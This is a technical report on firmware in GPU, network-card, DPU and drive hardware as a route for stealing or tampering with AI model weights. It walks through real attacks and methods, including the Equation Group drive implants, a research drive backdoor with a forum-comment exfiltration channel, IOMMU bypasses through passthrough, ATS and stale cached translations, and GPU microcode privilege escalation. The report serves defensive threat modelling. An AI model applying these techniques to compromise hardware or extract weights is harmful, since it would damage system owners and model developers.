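# GPU, network card and DPU firmware as an attack surface in accelerator servers

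## The processors inside an accelerator server and who can attack them

An accelerator server is a computer built around graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models. Its main processors (CPUs), their memory and the operating system or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) make up the host, where most security software runs. The GPUs, network cards, switches and drives around the host contain many smaller processors. Each of these runs firmware, which is software stored in the device's flash memory or loaded by the driver at start-up.

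That firmware is attractive to attackers because many of the devices can read and write the host's memory, or a GPU's, without involving the CPU. A device running hostile code may therefore reach data that the operating system protects. In an AI company's servers, that data includes model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. An attacker could copy the weights to run the model without its maker's consent, or change them to alter the model's behaviour. Firmware in flash also remains in place when an owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system.

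### The parts of an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA, whose GPUs most AI data centres use, sells the DGX B300 server and publishes its parts list and firmware versions. The parts list includes two Intel Xeon CPUs and eight B300 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each. Two NVSwitch chips let the GPUs address each other's memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's own GPU-to-GPU link. Eight ConnectX-8 network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster, and two BlueField-3 cards connect it to the storage and management networks. A BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own general-purpose processor cores and operating system. Ten solid-state drives hold the server's operating system and cached data. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a replaceable module, lets administrators manage the server remotely over a separate network port. Most of these parts connect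 to the host over PCIe, the standard link for GPUs, network cards and drives.

According to NVIDIA, the older DGX B200 has the same layout with ConnectX-7 cards. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* already lists a successor with Rubin GPUs, ConnectX-9 cards and BlueField-4 DPUs.

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware entries, 15 for the CPU tray and six for the GPU tray. Some are for parts that few buyers would think of as programmable, such as the power supplies, whose entry has three version numbers. One entry covers all eight GPUs and another all eight ConnectX-8 cards, so the server has well over 21 chips with firmware. The images also change often. Five of the six GPU-tray images are newer than those in the previous release's guide, *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, and the newer release includes security updates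 for that tray.

A single GPU contains several processors. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the layout of NVIDIA's H100, an earlier data-centre GPU, and describe three microcontrollers:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the signatures of other firmware.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources.
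- SEC2 does security work such as decrypting incoming data and wiping memory.

NVIDIA documents little of this, so the researchers instrumented the open parts of its driver and compared what they saw with patents and talks. They could not determine every processor's role. For example, an NVIDIA talk attributes attestation (the GPU's signed report of its own firmware) to the FSP, while the patents attribute it to SEC2.

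The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the microcontroller used in NVIDIA GPUs up to the Ampere generation of 2020. Each Falcon core has its own instruction and data memory and a small engine that can copy to and from both GPU memory and the host's memory, with a protection unit to limit its access. A core that manages power may therefore be physically able to reach the host's data.

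The network cards deserve as much attention. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists a separate PCIe switch and signal repeaters, each with its own firmware, in the GPU tray of the older H100 and H200 servers. The B300's GPU tray has no such entries. Its ConnectX-8 cards connect directly to the GPUs, and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) list PCIe switching as one use of the card's 48 lanes. Traffic between host and GPU therefore probably crosses the network card too, which would make that card's firmware more valuable to an attacker than it was two generations ago.

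BlueField-3 is a second computer inside the server. According to NVIDIA, its chip combines 64-bit Arm cores, a ConnectX-7 network adapter and a PCIe switch, and the card has its own BMC, a 128 GB solid-state drive and additional flash storage.

| Device | Processors inside | Firmware and where it sits | Who can submit a new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPUs (2) | x86 cores | System BIOS, in flash on the motherboard | BMC administrator, root on the host |
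| GPUs (8) | FSP, GSP, SEC2 and others | VBIOS (the image that initialises the GPU) in flash; GSP firmware in the driver package | BMC administrator or root for flash; whoever controls the driver for the GSP |
| NVSwitches (2) | Embedded controllers | Flash image, part of the GPU-tray package | BMC administrator, root on the host |
| PCIe switches (2, Broadcom) | Embedded controllers | Flash image | BMC administrator, root on the host |
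| ConnectX-8 cards (8) | Embedded cores | Flash on the card | Root on the host, BMC administrator |
| BlueField-3 DPUs (2) | Arm cores, network adapter, own BMC | Firmware in flash; Arm operating system on the card's own storage | Root on the host by default; the card's own administrator |
| Drives (10) | Drive controller | Flash on the drive | Root on the host |
| BMC | A small computer | Flash on its module | BMC administrator, root on the host |

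The last column lists who can send new firmware to a device, which doesn't guarantee that the device will run it. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes updating the DGX H100 and H200 either through the BMC's network interface or from the host's operating system. Network cards also have a host tool, documented in NVIDIA's *flint*, that writes images to the card's flash and can also write single words at chosen addresses. Without restrictions, this tool would let root put anything on the card. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* describes the countermeasure, available from the ConnectX-4 generation on. The card verifies a digital signature on any new image, whether it comes from the host, the network or a BMC, and disables random access to the flash. An attacker then needs a flaw in the check, a stolen signing key, an old signed image with a known bug, or physical access to the flash chip.

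The operator of a BlueField card can choose whether it trusts the host. NVIDIA's *Installation for DPU Mode* warns that a new card trusts the host, and tells the user to disable a host interface called RShim during set-up. A stricter configuration, Zero Trust mode, also restricts flashing from the host, according to NVIDIA's *Initial Configuration*.

### What a reinstall removes

An owner who suspects a break-in usually erases the drives and reinstalls the operating system. Whether this removes hostile code depends on where the code was.

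The driver is ordinary host software that runs on the CPUs with kernel privileges, and a reinstall replaces it. GSP firmware runs on the GPU but ships with the driver. Gu and colleagues observed that at each start, the driver unpacks two GSP images from its own package, places them in host memory and sends the FSP a request to start the GSP; signature checks follow before either image runs. A clean driver package therefore provides clean GSP firmware. Because the firmware ships with the driver, the DGX firmware list includes the VBIOS but not the GSP.

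Reinstalling the host's operating system does not change the VBIOS, the network card's firmware or the firmware of the switches and drives, which are all stored in flash. It also does not change a BlueField's Arm operating system. NVIDIA offers one type of update file that replaces both the Arm operating system and the card's firmware, and another that replaces only the firmware, so an owner who uses the second to clean up a compromised card leaves the Arm operating system as it was. The boot ROM, the first code that a security processor runs, is part of the silicon, so neither attackers nor the vendor can change it.

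Firmware that a driver starts can still persist in flash. For example, the Linux driver nova-core reads some microcontroller code from the VBIOS, which is stored in flash, and then has the GPU load that code from host memory.

Administrators have to track all these versions separately, because a server with an up-to-date driver can still have old firmware on its network card. Cisco's guide to its UCS C880A M8 GPU server lists the NVIDIA driver as version 580.173.02, the ConnectX-8 firmware as 40.47.2526 and the BMC firmware under a third number.

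### A block of weights on its way to a GPU

Suppose a DGX B300 is about to run a model and needs one gibibyte of its weights from a storage server elsewhere in the building.

PCIe devices communicate by sending reads and writes to addresses. The host's memory occupies some of those addresses, and each device has its own windows, known as base address registers (BARs). A write into one of a GPU's windows can land in GPU memory. When a device issues these reads and writes itself, without the CPU copying the data, it performs direct memory access (DMA). NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes the steps of an ordinary DMA transfer. A program names a buffer, and the kernel driver translates it into a list of physical memory pages and pins them so that they don't move. The driver then gives the list to the device, which moves the data.

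Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends this across a network. A program registers part of its memory with the network card, and another machine's card can then read or write that part without a CPU handling the contents. In GPUDirect RDMA, the registered memory is on a GPU.

The weights travel as follows.

1. The loading program, on the CPU, reserves a buffer in GPU memory and asks NVIDIA's storage library to fill it from a file.
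2. The NVIDIA driver pins the buffer and exposes it through one of the GPU's windows. It does so in pages of 64 KB, so one gibibyte takes 16,384 of them. If the window is too small, the software splits the transfer into pieces.
3. The network card's driver gives the card, here a BlueField-3, the resulting addresses, and the card sends a request to the storage server.
4. The storage server answers with RDMA writes. The BlueField matches each arriving packet to the transfer, looks up the destination and issues PCIe writes to the GPU's window.
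5. Those writes pass through PCIe switches, or through the CPU's PCIe hardware, and arrive in GPU memory without stopping in the host's.
6. The card reports that it has finished, and the CPU starts the computation that uses the weights.

Without the direct path, the data would first go to a temporary "bounce buffer" in host memory and then be copied again to the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025), avoiding the extra copy is faster and reduces the load on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GPUDirect Storage* confirms that the direct path also works for drives on other machines.

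The CPU chose the addresses but never handled the weights, all of which passed through the network card. Hostile firmware on that card could copy the weights, change them in transit or write them somewhere else, and software on the host would have nothing to inspect. Encrypting the connection to the storage server may not help, because the card itself may decrypt the traffic and so have access to the plaintext. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) list decryption of common network protocols among the adapter's functions. GPUDirect RDMA also weakens the host's defences, because according to NVIDIA it requires the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which addresses a device can reach, to be off or to pass addresses through unchanged.

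A cloud provider may divide one server among several customers. A PCIe feature called SR-IOV lets one network card appear as many. The provider keeps the physical function, which controls the card, and gives each virtual machine a virtual function (VF) that looks like a separate card. The virtual machine's driver then sends commands straight to the hardware, which is faster than passing each one through the hypervisor. But all the customers share one chip and one firmware image, which must keep their traffic and memory separate.

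### Where attackers start

Attackers on these machines may want to persist through a reinstall (persistence), control the host, steal weights and other data, or tamper with a model or its results. What they gain by compromising firmware depends on the access they already have.

**A tenant with a virtual function or a GPU container** has paid for a share of the machine and has no permission to write to flash. Programs in a container reach the GPU through the host's driver. A tenant with a virtual machine runs the driver for its virtual function, or for a whole GPU if it rents one, and can send the device malformed commands. To escape, the tenant needs a bug in how the driver or the firmware handles such commands. The interface is large, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 command types on the channel between the NVIDIA driver and the GSP. A successful attacker could take control of the host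 or read another tenant's memory. Gu and colleagues also note that published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs typically assume that attacker and victim share an execution environment with direct access to the GPU, so a provider that gives each customer whole GPUs removes much of the opportunity for such attacks.

An intruder with **root on the host** can already do most of the damage. Unless confidential computing is on, host administrators can read and change a GPU's memory through its PCIe windows, so stealing weights from a running server takes no firmware attack. Compromising firmware lets this intruder persist and stay hidden, and may also offer a way around confidential computing, which keeps a workload in hardware-protected memory that the host's operator cannot read. Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's version allows the attacker to control the hypervisor and the BMC, flash the VBIOS,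 and move GPUs between virtual machines. An intruder who controls only the BMC belongs in this category too, because the BMC can update firmware without the host's cooperation.

**A sender on the network** has no account on the server and can only send it packets. The network card parses those packets before any host software sees them, so a bug in the parser could let the attacker run code on the card and then try to reach the host or a GPU through DMA. Such bugs are rare. The ConnectX-8 cards connect to the cluster network and the BlueFields connect to storage and management, so the sender will usually be an already compromised machine in the same data centre. An intruder with such a bug could spread from server to server.

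**A previous tenant of a bare-metal machine** may try to persist on it and then steal from whoever rents it next. Some providers rent out entire servers with no hypervisor. The customer is legitimately root and has days or months to work on the devices. Erasing the drives between customers does not remove an implant in flash. Restarting the machine may even help the attacker, because NVIDIA prescribes a power cycle to activate new firmware in the GPU tray and PCIe switches of the DGX H100 and H200. A provider has to check or rewrite the firmware, or prevent tenants from writing to it.

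**Someone in the supply chain or with physical access.** A worker at a factory, shipping depot or repair shop can swap a card or attach a programmer directly to a flash chip, which bypasses every restriction that the host or the card's firmware places on updates. Signature checks at start-up can still catch an altered image if the device runs them at every start and not only when it accepts an update. The attacker's first aim is again persistence, with the advantage that the implant is in place before the owner first inspects the device. Gu and colleagues count removing a GPU from its slot among the attacks to defend against, but exclude opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An attacker inside the vendor who had the signing key would not need to handle the hardware, because they could produce firmware that every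 device of that model accepts as genuine.

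## Firmware implants in hard drives and other peripherals

Hard drives are among the few components in which researchers have found real-world firmware attacks, although many details of those attacks remain unknown. A drive is an attractive target because every file the host saves on it passes through the drive's firmware.

### The Equation Group's drive module

In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky published its findings on an espionage group it called the Equation Group, which had been active since at least 2001. According to Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), two of the group's malware platforms for Windows included a module that could rewrite a hard drive's firmware. The module also let other malware store data in sectors hidden from the operating system. Both the rewritten firmware and the hidden data survive formatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system.

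Kaspersky recovered two versions. If their timestamps are genuine, the group compiled the first in 2010 and the second in 2013. The 2010 version could reprogram six categories of drive, from Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. The 2013 version covered 12 categories and added Hitachi and Toshiba drives, as well as solid-state drives from Micron, OCZ and others.

The module could install new firmware without exploiting a bug, because the drives accepted firmware from any program that knew the right commands. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told Threatpost, a security news site, that this was "a flaw in the design". Many of the commands were undocumented and differed from maker to maker, and Kamluk's team needed months to understand them.

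Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group but found the drive module on only a few of them. It concluded that the group probably kept the module for its most valuable targets or for unusual circumstances. The true number of victims could be higher, because the count included only machines that ran Kaspersky's products or contacted attack servers the company had taken over.

Kaspersky obtained the software that installed the implant but, Kamluk said, not the firmware itself. A leaked catalogue of the US National Security Agency (NSA) strongly suggests what the implant did. Schneier's *IRATEMONK* reproduces the entry for a tool of that name, which hid in drive firmware and replaced the master boot record, the first code that a PC of that era read from its disk. The tool supported drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, the same four makers as the 2010 module. In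 Reuters' *Russian researchers expose breakthrough US spying programme* (2015), a former NSA employee confirmed Kaspersky's analysis, and the agency declined to comment.

The independent analyst trulycrisp has since taken apart the 2010 version, the only one with a public sample. The resulting paper, *Drive Firmware Security*, found that the module carried out one low-level operation at a time and relied on the attackers' remote server for most decisions. It also corrected Kaspersky's account of a routine that searches a Western Digital drive's memory for certain instructions. Kaspersky had described the routine as part of writing firmware. According to trulycrisp, it looks for a marker, left by an implant already in place, that gives the location of the implant's hidden data. When trulycrisp tried the search on a 2010 drive with ordinary firmware, it found no match.

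Nobody outside the group knows how it learned the drives' internals. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, told Reuters that there was "zero chance" of rewriting drive firmware from public information and that the group must have had the makers' source code. Western Digital said it had not given source code to government agencies, and the other makers would not say whether they had. trulycrisp infers only that the group probably had some internal documents. A 2006 manual for one of Western Digital's internal tools describes many, but not all, of the commands the module used.

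### An academic backdoor

Raiu's "zero chance" claim was too strong. Fourteen months earlier, Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues had modified the firmware of an ordinary commercial drive using only public information and reverse engineering (*Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, 2013). Boot messages in the slides for *Exploring the impact of a hard drive backdoor* (Zaddach, 2014) show that the drive was a Seagate.

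The drive's update files were in a proprietary format, so the researchers began with the running drive. A serial port on its jumper pins gave access to a diagnostic menu that could print parts of memory. A second menu, in the boot ROM, also let them write to memory, so they used it to load their own small debugger. They used the debugger to trace how the drive handled a write and to work out the update format. They then built an update that contained the original firmware and their backdoor, and the manufacturer's update tool could install it. The research required physical access to a drive, but an attacker with the finished file would need only administrator rights on the host.

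The backdoor sits between the drive's cache and the code that writes to the magnetic disks. It checks each block for a trigger sequence of bytes and, if it finds one, replaces the data before it is written. The drive has already reported the write as complete, so the extra work is not visible to the host. A backdoor of this kind could also detect the operating system's login program as the host saves it, and store a version that accepts the attacker's password.

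Zaddach and colleagues also designed a way to get data out without an account on the server. In their example, the drive stores the database of a web forum.

1. The attacker posts a comment that contains the trigger and the number of a disk sector.
2. The web server and database process the comment as usual, and it eventually reaches the drive.
3. The firmware overwrites part of the comment with the contents of the requested sector, encoded as text.
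4. The attacker opens the forum page and reads the stolen data in the comment.

Linux keeps recently written blocks in memory, so the attacker has to wait or post dummy comments until the host reads the altered block back from the drive.

The researchers tested this channel only in an emulator, because their modified firmware became unstable on the real drive when it read several blocks in a row. In the emulator, they retrieved the server's file of password hashes in 40 seconds and reached 74 KB per second. At that rate a terabyte of model weights would take about five months, so the channel suits passwords and keys much better than weights.

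On the real drive, with the file system's cache off, the average write speed over 30 runs was 37.57 MB/s with the backdoor and 37.91 MB/s without it, a difference of 0.9%. Changing the cable had a larger effect. With the cache on, the two versions were indistinguishable in speed.

The work took roughly ten person-months. The paper doesn't give a cost, but the equipment was an ordinary desktop computer, a relay, and some cables and adapters. Zaddach and colleagues concluded that moderately funded criminals could do the same. Kaspersky's *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there* (2015) estimated months of development and "millions in investment". The first estimate is for an unfinished backdoor for one drive, while Kaspersky's is for a tool that covered 12 categories of drive and that the Equation Group trusted on its most important targets. The lower estimate is more convincing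 for a single model, especially since another researcher, Jeroen Domburg, independently modified a different maker's drive at about the same time.

Zaddach and colleagues mainly recommended encrypting data before it reaches the drive. Encryption inside the drive does not help, because the backdoor can act before the drive encrypts the data.

### Expansion ROMs

A peripheral can also attack the host by supplying code for the host's CPU to run. A motherboard's firmware cannot contain start-up code for every device, so some cards carry their own in an expansion ROM, also called an option ROM. The CPU runs this code before the operating system loads. According to Infosec Institute's *Malicious code execution in PCI expansion ROM*, the devices that need an expansion ROM include display cards and devices that can boot an operating system.

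*Implementing and Detecting a PCI Rootkit* (Heasman, 2007) proposed hiding a rootkit there, malware that conceals itself from the operating system. *Researcher sees ROM as rootkit home* (SecurityFocus, 2007) reported Heasman's warning that the rewritable memory on graphics cards was an easy hiding place. The hostile code gains control of the CPU very early, but it has to enter the host's memory to do anything. Zaddach and colleagues point out that software that checks the integrity of the operating system's kernel can find it there, whereas their backdoor never leaves the drive.

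The main defence is Secure Boot, a feature of UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts a PC or server. The host keeps one database of accepted signatures and another of forbidden ones. Microsoft's *UEFI Validation Option ROM Guidance* says that the host may start an image only if its signature is in the first database and not in the second. It also says that some early versions did not check option ROMs by default, because no signed ones existed while Secure Boot was being developed. The widely used open-source code still had this gap in August 2013, so a computer could run an unsigned option ROM even with Secure Boot on.

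Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, warned that attackers can use signed UEFI modules with exploitable flaws to get past signature checks. An owner can reduce this risk by accepting fewer signatures. For example, ArchWiki's *Talk:Unified Extensible Firmware Interface/Secure Boot* mentions registering the hash of a video card's UEFI driver, which approves that exact file.

Secure Boot checks only code that runs on the host's CPU. On a modern server, IRATEMONK's method would require the drive to supply an altered boot loader, which Secure Boot would block. Secure Boot does not check the firmware that runs on the processors in drives, GPUs or network cards.

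### Comparing drives with accelerators

The drive attacks relied on firmware updates without an effective signature check. In 2013, Zaddach and colleagues found signed firmware on some RAID controllers and USB sticks but considered these to be exceptions. Both teams also depended on commands or menus that the makers had not documented for customers.

Owners had no reliable way to inspect a drive afterwards. Raiu said in a press release (Kaspersky, 2015) that most drives had functions for writing firmware but none for reading it back. The Equation module could, however, read a Western Digital drive's flash and firmware files. trulycrisp repeated the process on the 2010 drive and recovered 24 of the 29 files that the module requests. But the drive's firmware carries out the read command, so a hostile version could return a clean copy. Zaddach notes that it could also refuse any update meant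 to remove it.

| | Hard drives, 2010–2013 | Current NVIDIA GPU | Current ConnectX network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit firmware | Root on the host | Root on the host, BMC administrator | Root on the host, BMC administrator |
| Signature check on firmware | Rare | Yes | Yes |
| Low-level access from the host | Undocumented commands that reach firmware storage | Large, mostly undocumented interface between driver and GSP | Direct flash writes, unless secure update disables them |
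| Evidence of what is running | The firmware's own answer | Signed attestation report | Signed report, if the card supports device authentication |
| Access to unencrypted data | No, if the host encrypts it first | Yes, in order to compute | Often, including traffic that the card decrypts |
| Route for stolen data | Through host software | Through the host or a network card | Its own network port |

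The signature check is the most important difference. The methods used on the drives would fail against a GPU or network card with a working check, because the attacker could not sign the altered image. But some checks are useless. For example, trulycrisp found that update files for the Phison S11, a controller common in cheap solid-state drives, include the public key used to verify them. Anyone can therefore alter the firmware, sign it with a new key and put the matching public key in the file. The controller also accepts unsigned files, and at start-up it verifies only a simple checksum.

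A sound design keeps the trusted key, or a hash of it, where an update cannot replace it, and checks the firmware's signature at every boot as well as at each update. Sandisk's *Protect Your Drive* describes enterprise drives that do both checks. An attacker may still find a bug in the genuine firmware and use it to take control while the firmware is running. Zaddach and colleagues expected such bugs to be easy to exploit in drives, because the firmware they analysed had none of the protections common in modern software.

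In other respects an accelerator server is a better target than a hard drive. The host can encrypt files before writing them to a drive, but a GPU needs unencrypted weights to compute with them. An implant on a network card, which Arrigo Triulzi demonstrated in 2008, doesn't need a web forum to communicate with the attacker because it can send packets itself.

Kaspersky expected drive implants to remain rare partly because every model needs its own altered firmware. That obstacle is much smaller in an AI cluster, which may contain thousands of identical GPUs and network cards, so one working implant could fit them all. But the attacker would have to develop it on much more expensive hardware and keep up with NVIDIA's frequent firmware releases.

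The Equation Group's work on hard drives is good evidence that a capable state will invest in firmware implants and save them for a few valuable targets, which could well include the weights of a frontier model. It is much weaker evidence that the same state could compromise a current GPU, because the drives had no effective signature check to defeat.

trulycrisp lists drives, the host's UEFI firmware and BMCs as places where researchers have found implants in real use, and does not mention GPUs or network cards. That absence is only mildly reassuring. More than four years passed between the 2010 module's timestamp and Kaspersky's report, and even then Kaspersky had only the installer.

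## How devices reach host memory and what the IOMMU stops

The drive backdoors worked on data that the host was saving or reading back. Hostile firmware on a GPU or network card can go further by using direct memory access (DMA) to reach host memory. The main hardware defence is the IOMMU, which sits between the PCIe devices and memory. Intel's version, VT-d, and AMD's version, AMD-Vi, work in much the same way.

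### A DMA request step by step

An operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory by giving each one its own table of addresses, which the CPU uses on every memory access. The IOMMU does the same for devices, such as a network card that needs to write a received packet to the host's memory. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) describes this process.

1. The card's driver has already asked the kernel to expose a buffer. The kernel chose a device address for the buffer and recorded in the card's table which page of physical memory that address stands for, and whether the card may read it, write it or both.
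2. The card sends a PCIe write that contains the device address, the packet and the card's own identifier.
3. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the card's table. PCIe identifiers have 16 bits, so there can be up to 65,536 tables, although most machines have only a few dozen devices.
4. The IOMMU looks for the address in the IOTLB, a small cache of recent translations. If the address isn't there, the IOMMU reads the table from memory and caches the result.
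5. The IOMMU checks the permissions. If the table has no entry for the address, or the entry doesn't allow writing, the request fails.
6. If the check succeeds, the IOMMU replaces the device address with the physical one, and the packet goes to memory.
7. Once the transfer is complete, the kernel deletes the table entry. It also has to clear the cached copy with a separate command, because the hardware does not update the cache when the table changes.

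A GPU does its own address translation before a request reaches the IOMMU. Programs on the GPU use virtual addresses, which the GPU looks up in page tables in its own memory. Each entry specifies whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory, and only requests for host memory go over PCIe to the IOMMU. The NVIDIA driver manages the GPU's page tables, and the host's operating system normally does not see them.

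### Gaps in the protection

The IOMMU controls access in whole pages, normally 4 KiB each. If a driver exposes a 2 KiB buffer to a device, the device can also reach whatever the kernel keeps in the other half of the page.

Clearing cached translations is slow, so the kernel may delay it. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes two Linux settings. In deferred mode, the default at the time, the kernel deleted table entries immediately but cleared the cache only after 250 deletions or 10 milliseconds, whichever came first. Until then, the device could still use the old translation to reach the memory, even if the kernel had given that memory to another program. In strict mode, the kernel clears each cached translation as soon as it deletes the entry. Markettos and colleagues cite measurements in which immediate clearing reduced throughput by as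 much as 80% for demanding workloads.

In passthrough mode, the IOMMU leaves device addresses unchanged and checks no permissions, so the device can reach all of the host's memory, as it could with the IOMMU off.

Address Translation Services (ATS) is a PCIe feature that lets a device keep its own cache of address translations. The device gets a translation from the IOMMU, then sets a bit in its requests to mark the address as already translated. The IOMMU does not look up such addresses again. An attacker who controls that bit can put any physical address in a request and reach any part of memory. Access Control Services (ACS), a set of controls in PCIe switches and ports, can block requests with the bit set, but doing so makes ATS useless.

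The IOMMU also gives no protection until the host's software turns it on. Many devices can use DMA while the machine is starting, and Markettos and colleagues list several earlier attacks that exploited this. One rewrote the IOMMU's tables while the kernel was still creating them. Another altered the hardware description that the operating system reads at start-up, so that the machine appeared to have no IOMMU. This gap matters for implants in flash because they may be running before the operating system is. Apple, and later Microsoft and its partners, closed it on their systems.

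Even a correctly configured IOMMU does not inspect what a device writes to the buffers it is allowed to use. The driver has to check that data, and Markettos and colleagues point out that most drivers were written when developers assumed the device was trustworthy.

### Why GPU servers relax these protections

The first reason is speed. Markettos and colleagues calculate that a 40 Gb/s network card may handle up to 60 million packets per second and need around 100 million DMA operations per second in each direction. The cards in current AI clusters are many times faster. They also cite an IOTLB that holds just 64 translations. With 4 KiB pages, those translations cover 256 KiB, while a gibibyte of data occupies 262,144 pages. With 2 MiB pages they cover 128 MiB, but the software then has to keep its data in large contiguous blocks.

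GPUs make this harder. Markettos and colleagues recorded the memory addresses that a network card, a drive controller and a graphics card used while ordinary applications ran. The network card reused a fairly small set of buffers, whereas the graphics card accessed small blocks scattered widely across memory. The graphics card workloads were games and graphics tests from before 2019, so the pattern for AI workloads may differ.

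Direct transfers between devices are the other main reason. If a GPU and a network card are connected to the same PCIe switch, the switch can forward requests directly from one to the other. The IOMMU is on the CPU's side of the switch, so these requests never reach it. An ACS setting called redirection makes the switch send the requests up to the CPU for checking and then back down. The detour adds delay and puts the traffic of several GPUs and network cards on a shared link, so many operators of bare-metal AI servers turn redirection off.

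With ACS redirection off, hostile firmware on a network card can read or write a GPU's memory windows without an IOMMU check, even if the IOMMU strictly restricts access to host memory. ACS may also be harder to rely on in the newest servers. In the DGX B300, the ConnectX-8 card probably acts as the PCIe switch for its GPU, so an attacker who controlled the card's firmware might also control the switch that enforces ACS.

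NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA also needs the IOMMU to be off or in passthrough mode, because it relies on an address referring to the same location for every device. In 2017, Zhu and colleagues reported a similar restriction on transfers between NVIDIA GPUs. An operator who wants full speed on bare metal therefore has a good reason to choose passthrough.

Some servers have no IOMMU protection because nobody turned it on. Zhu and colleagues found that Ubuntu 15.04, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and other major distributions left Intel's IOMMU off, and that some server makers also disabled it in the BIOS. Those Linux versions are old, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) still describes a disabled IOMMU as the default in BIOS settings. Administrators need to check both the BIOS and kernel settings on each server model.

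### What changes under virtualisation

A cloud provider that gives a virtual machine its own GPU or network card cannot use the IOMMU's passthrough mode for that device. (This mode is different from "PCI passthrough", a term administrators use for giving a device to a virtual machine.) The driver inside the virtual machine gives the device addresses that are valid only there, so the IOMMU has to translate them into the host's physical addresses. The IOMMU's translation table also prevents the device from accessing the memory of the hypervisor and other customers.

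The table usually covers all the memory of the virtual machine that uses the GPU, so a compromised GPU can still read all of that memory unless the guest operating system sets up further restrictions.

Redirection also has to be on wherever a switch connects different customers' devices. Otherwise one customer's GPU could reach another's through the switch. Linux groups together devices that can reach each other without an IOMMU check, and a hypervisor has to assign each group as a whole.

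Redirection slows transfers between a GPU and a network card in the same virtual machine, but ATS can recover much of the speed. The network card gets the translation from the IOMMU in advance, and a suitably configured switch forwards the translated request straight to the GPU. The provider then depends on the card to mark a request as translated only if its address came from the IOMMU. If the card's firmware controls that marking, a firmware flaw could break the separation between customers.

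Virtual functions depend on the card in a similar way. Each has its own identifier and IOMMU table, but the physical card writes the identifier into each request. Hostile firmware might be able to use all of these identifiers and so reach the memory of every customer with a virtual function on the card. Markettos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a device used a genuine network card's identifier to write false packets into memory. For confidential virtual machines, the TDISP standard adds checks before a device can access private memory.

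### Altered microcode on an NVIDIA GPU

Zhu and colleagues showed that a small processor inside a GPU could take over the host. They used a Tesla C2075, an early data-centre card whose Falcon microcontrollers accepted unsigned code. From the Linux driver nouveau, they took the open-source microcode for the Falcon core that switches the GPU between programs, and added 4 KB of their own code to the original 3 KB.

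The attacker needed enough privilege to load a kernel module once, to install the microcode. After that, an ordinary user account was enough to trigger the attack. An unprivileged GPU program filled 3 GB of GPU memory with copies of a chosen string. The microcode regularly checked five locations in that memory, and it found the string in all ten trials. It then used DMA to overwrite the credentials of a shell process in host memory, which gave the shell root privileges.

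The researchers found no sign of the microcode in the host's memory or in the GPU's memory windows, because it was in the Falcon core's own small memory. They also divided its work into short steps, so that a simple graphics test ran at the same frame rate as before. They built the full attack only for nouveau. With NVIDIA's own microcode, they confirmed only that they could insert simple pieces of code.

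The attack worked with the IOMMU off or in passthrough mode. Zhu and colleagues got past strict mode by keeping a translation in the IOMMU's cache after erasing it from the IOMMU's table. An intruder with kernel privileges first added a table entry for memory that the GPU was not supposed to reach. A GPU program then used the address once, so the IOMMU cached the translation. The intruder erased the entry without clearing the cache. Strict mode clears a cached translation only when the kernel itself removes the entry, so this one stayed in the cache, where a tool that inspected the table would have missed it.

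The cached translation lasted until other traffic pushed it out, so the researchers measured how long this took on a desktop machine:

| Network traffic | Average rate | Translation still usable after | With regular use by the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle SSH connection | 10 bit/s | More than 24 hours | Not needed |
| Web radio | 130 kbit/s | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Web video at 480p | 2 Mbit/s | 1 minute | At least 1 hour |

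Video at 720p made the method fail even when the GPU used the translation every minute. On a busy AI server, a network card that shared an IOMMU cache with the GPU would probably push the translation out almost immediately.

Deferred mode also defeated the method, because it regularly empties the whole cache. But the method worked in strict mode, which administrators had considered safer, and an intruder with kernel privileges can switch to that mode by changing a single kernel variable.

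The attack is much less useful today. From the Maxwell generation of 2014 onwards, NVIDIA required signatures on code that uses the Falcon cores' more powerful functions. Zhu and colleagues report that most but not all cores in the later Pascal GPUs denied unsigned code access to physical memory. Even on the old card, the implant did not survive a restart, because the driver loaded fresh microcode whenever it initialised the GPU. The implant mainly let an intruder who had briefly been root keep hidden access after losing root.

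### Thunderclap

The attacker in Zhu and colleagues' work could edit the IOMMU's tables from the host. Markettos and colleagues studied what a malicious device could do by itself, using an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) programmed to behave like a working Intel 82574L network card. The operating system loaded its normal driver and exchanged packets with the device, which gave the device access to the driver's buffers.

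The team tested nine laptops, desktops and servers. Where an operating system supported the IOMMU but left it off, they turned it on.

| Operating system | IOMMU use at the time | What the device could do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | None | Read and change all memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only for an optional security feature, with one table for all devices | Read and change almost all memory of the main system |
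| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On by default, with one table for all devices | Read VPN traffic in plain text; open a root shell on versions before 10.12.4 |
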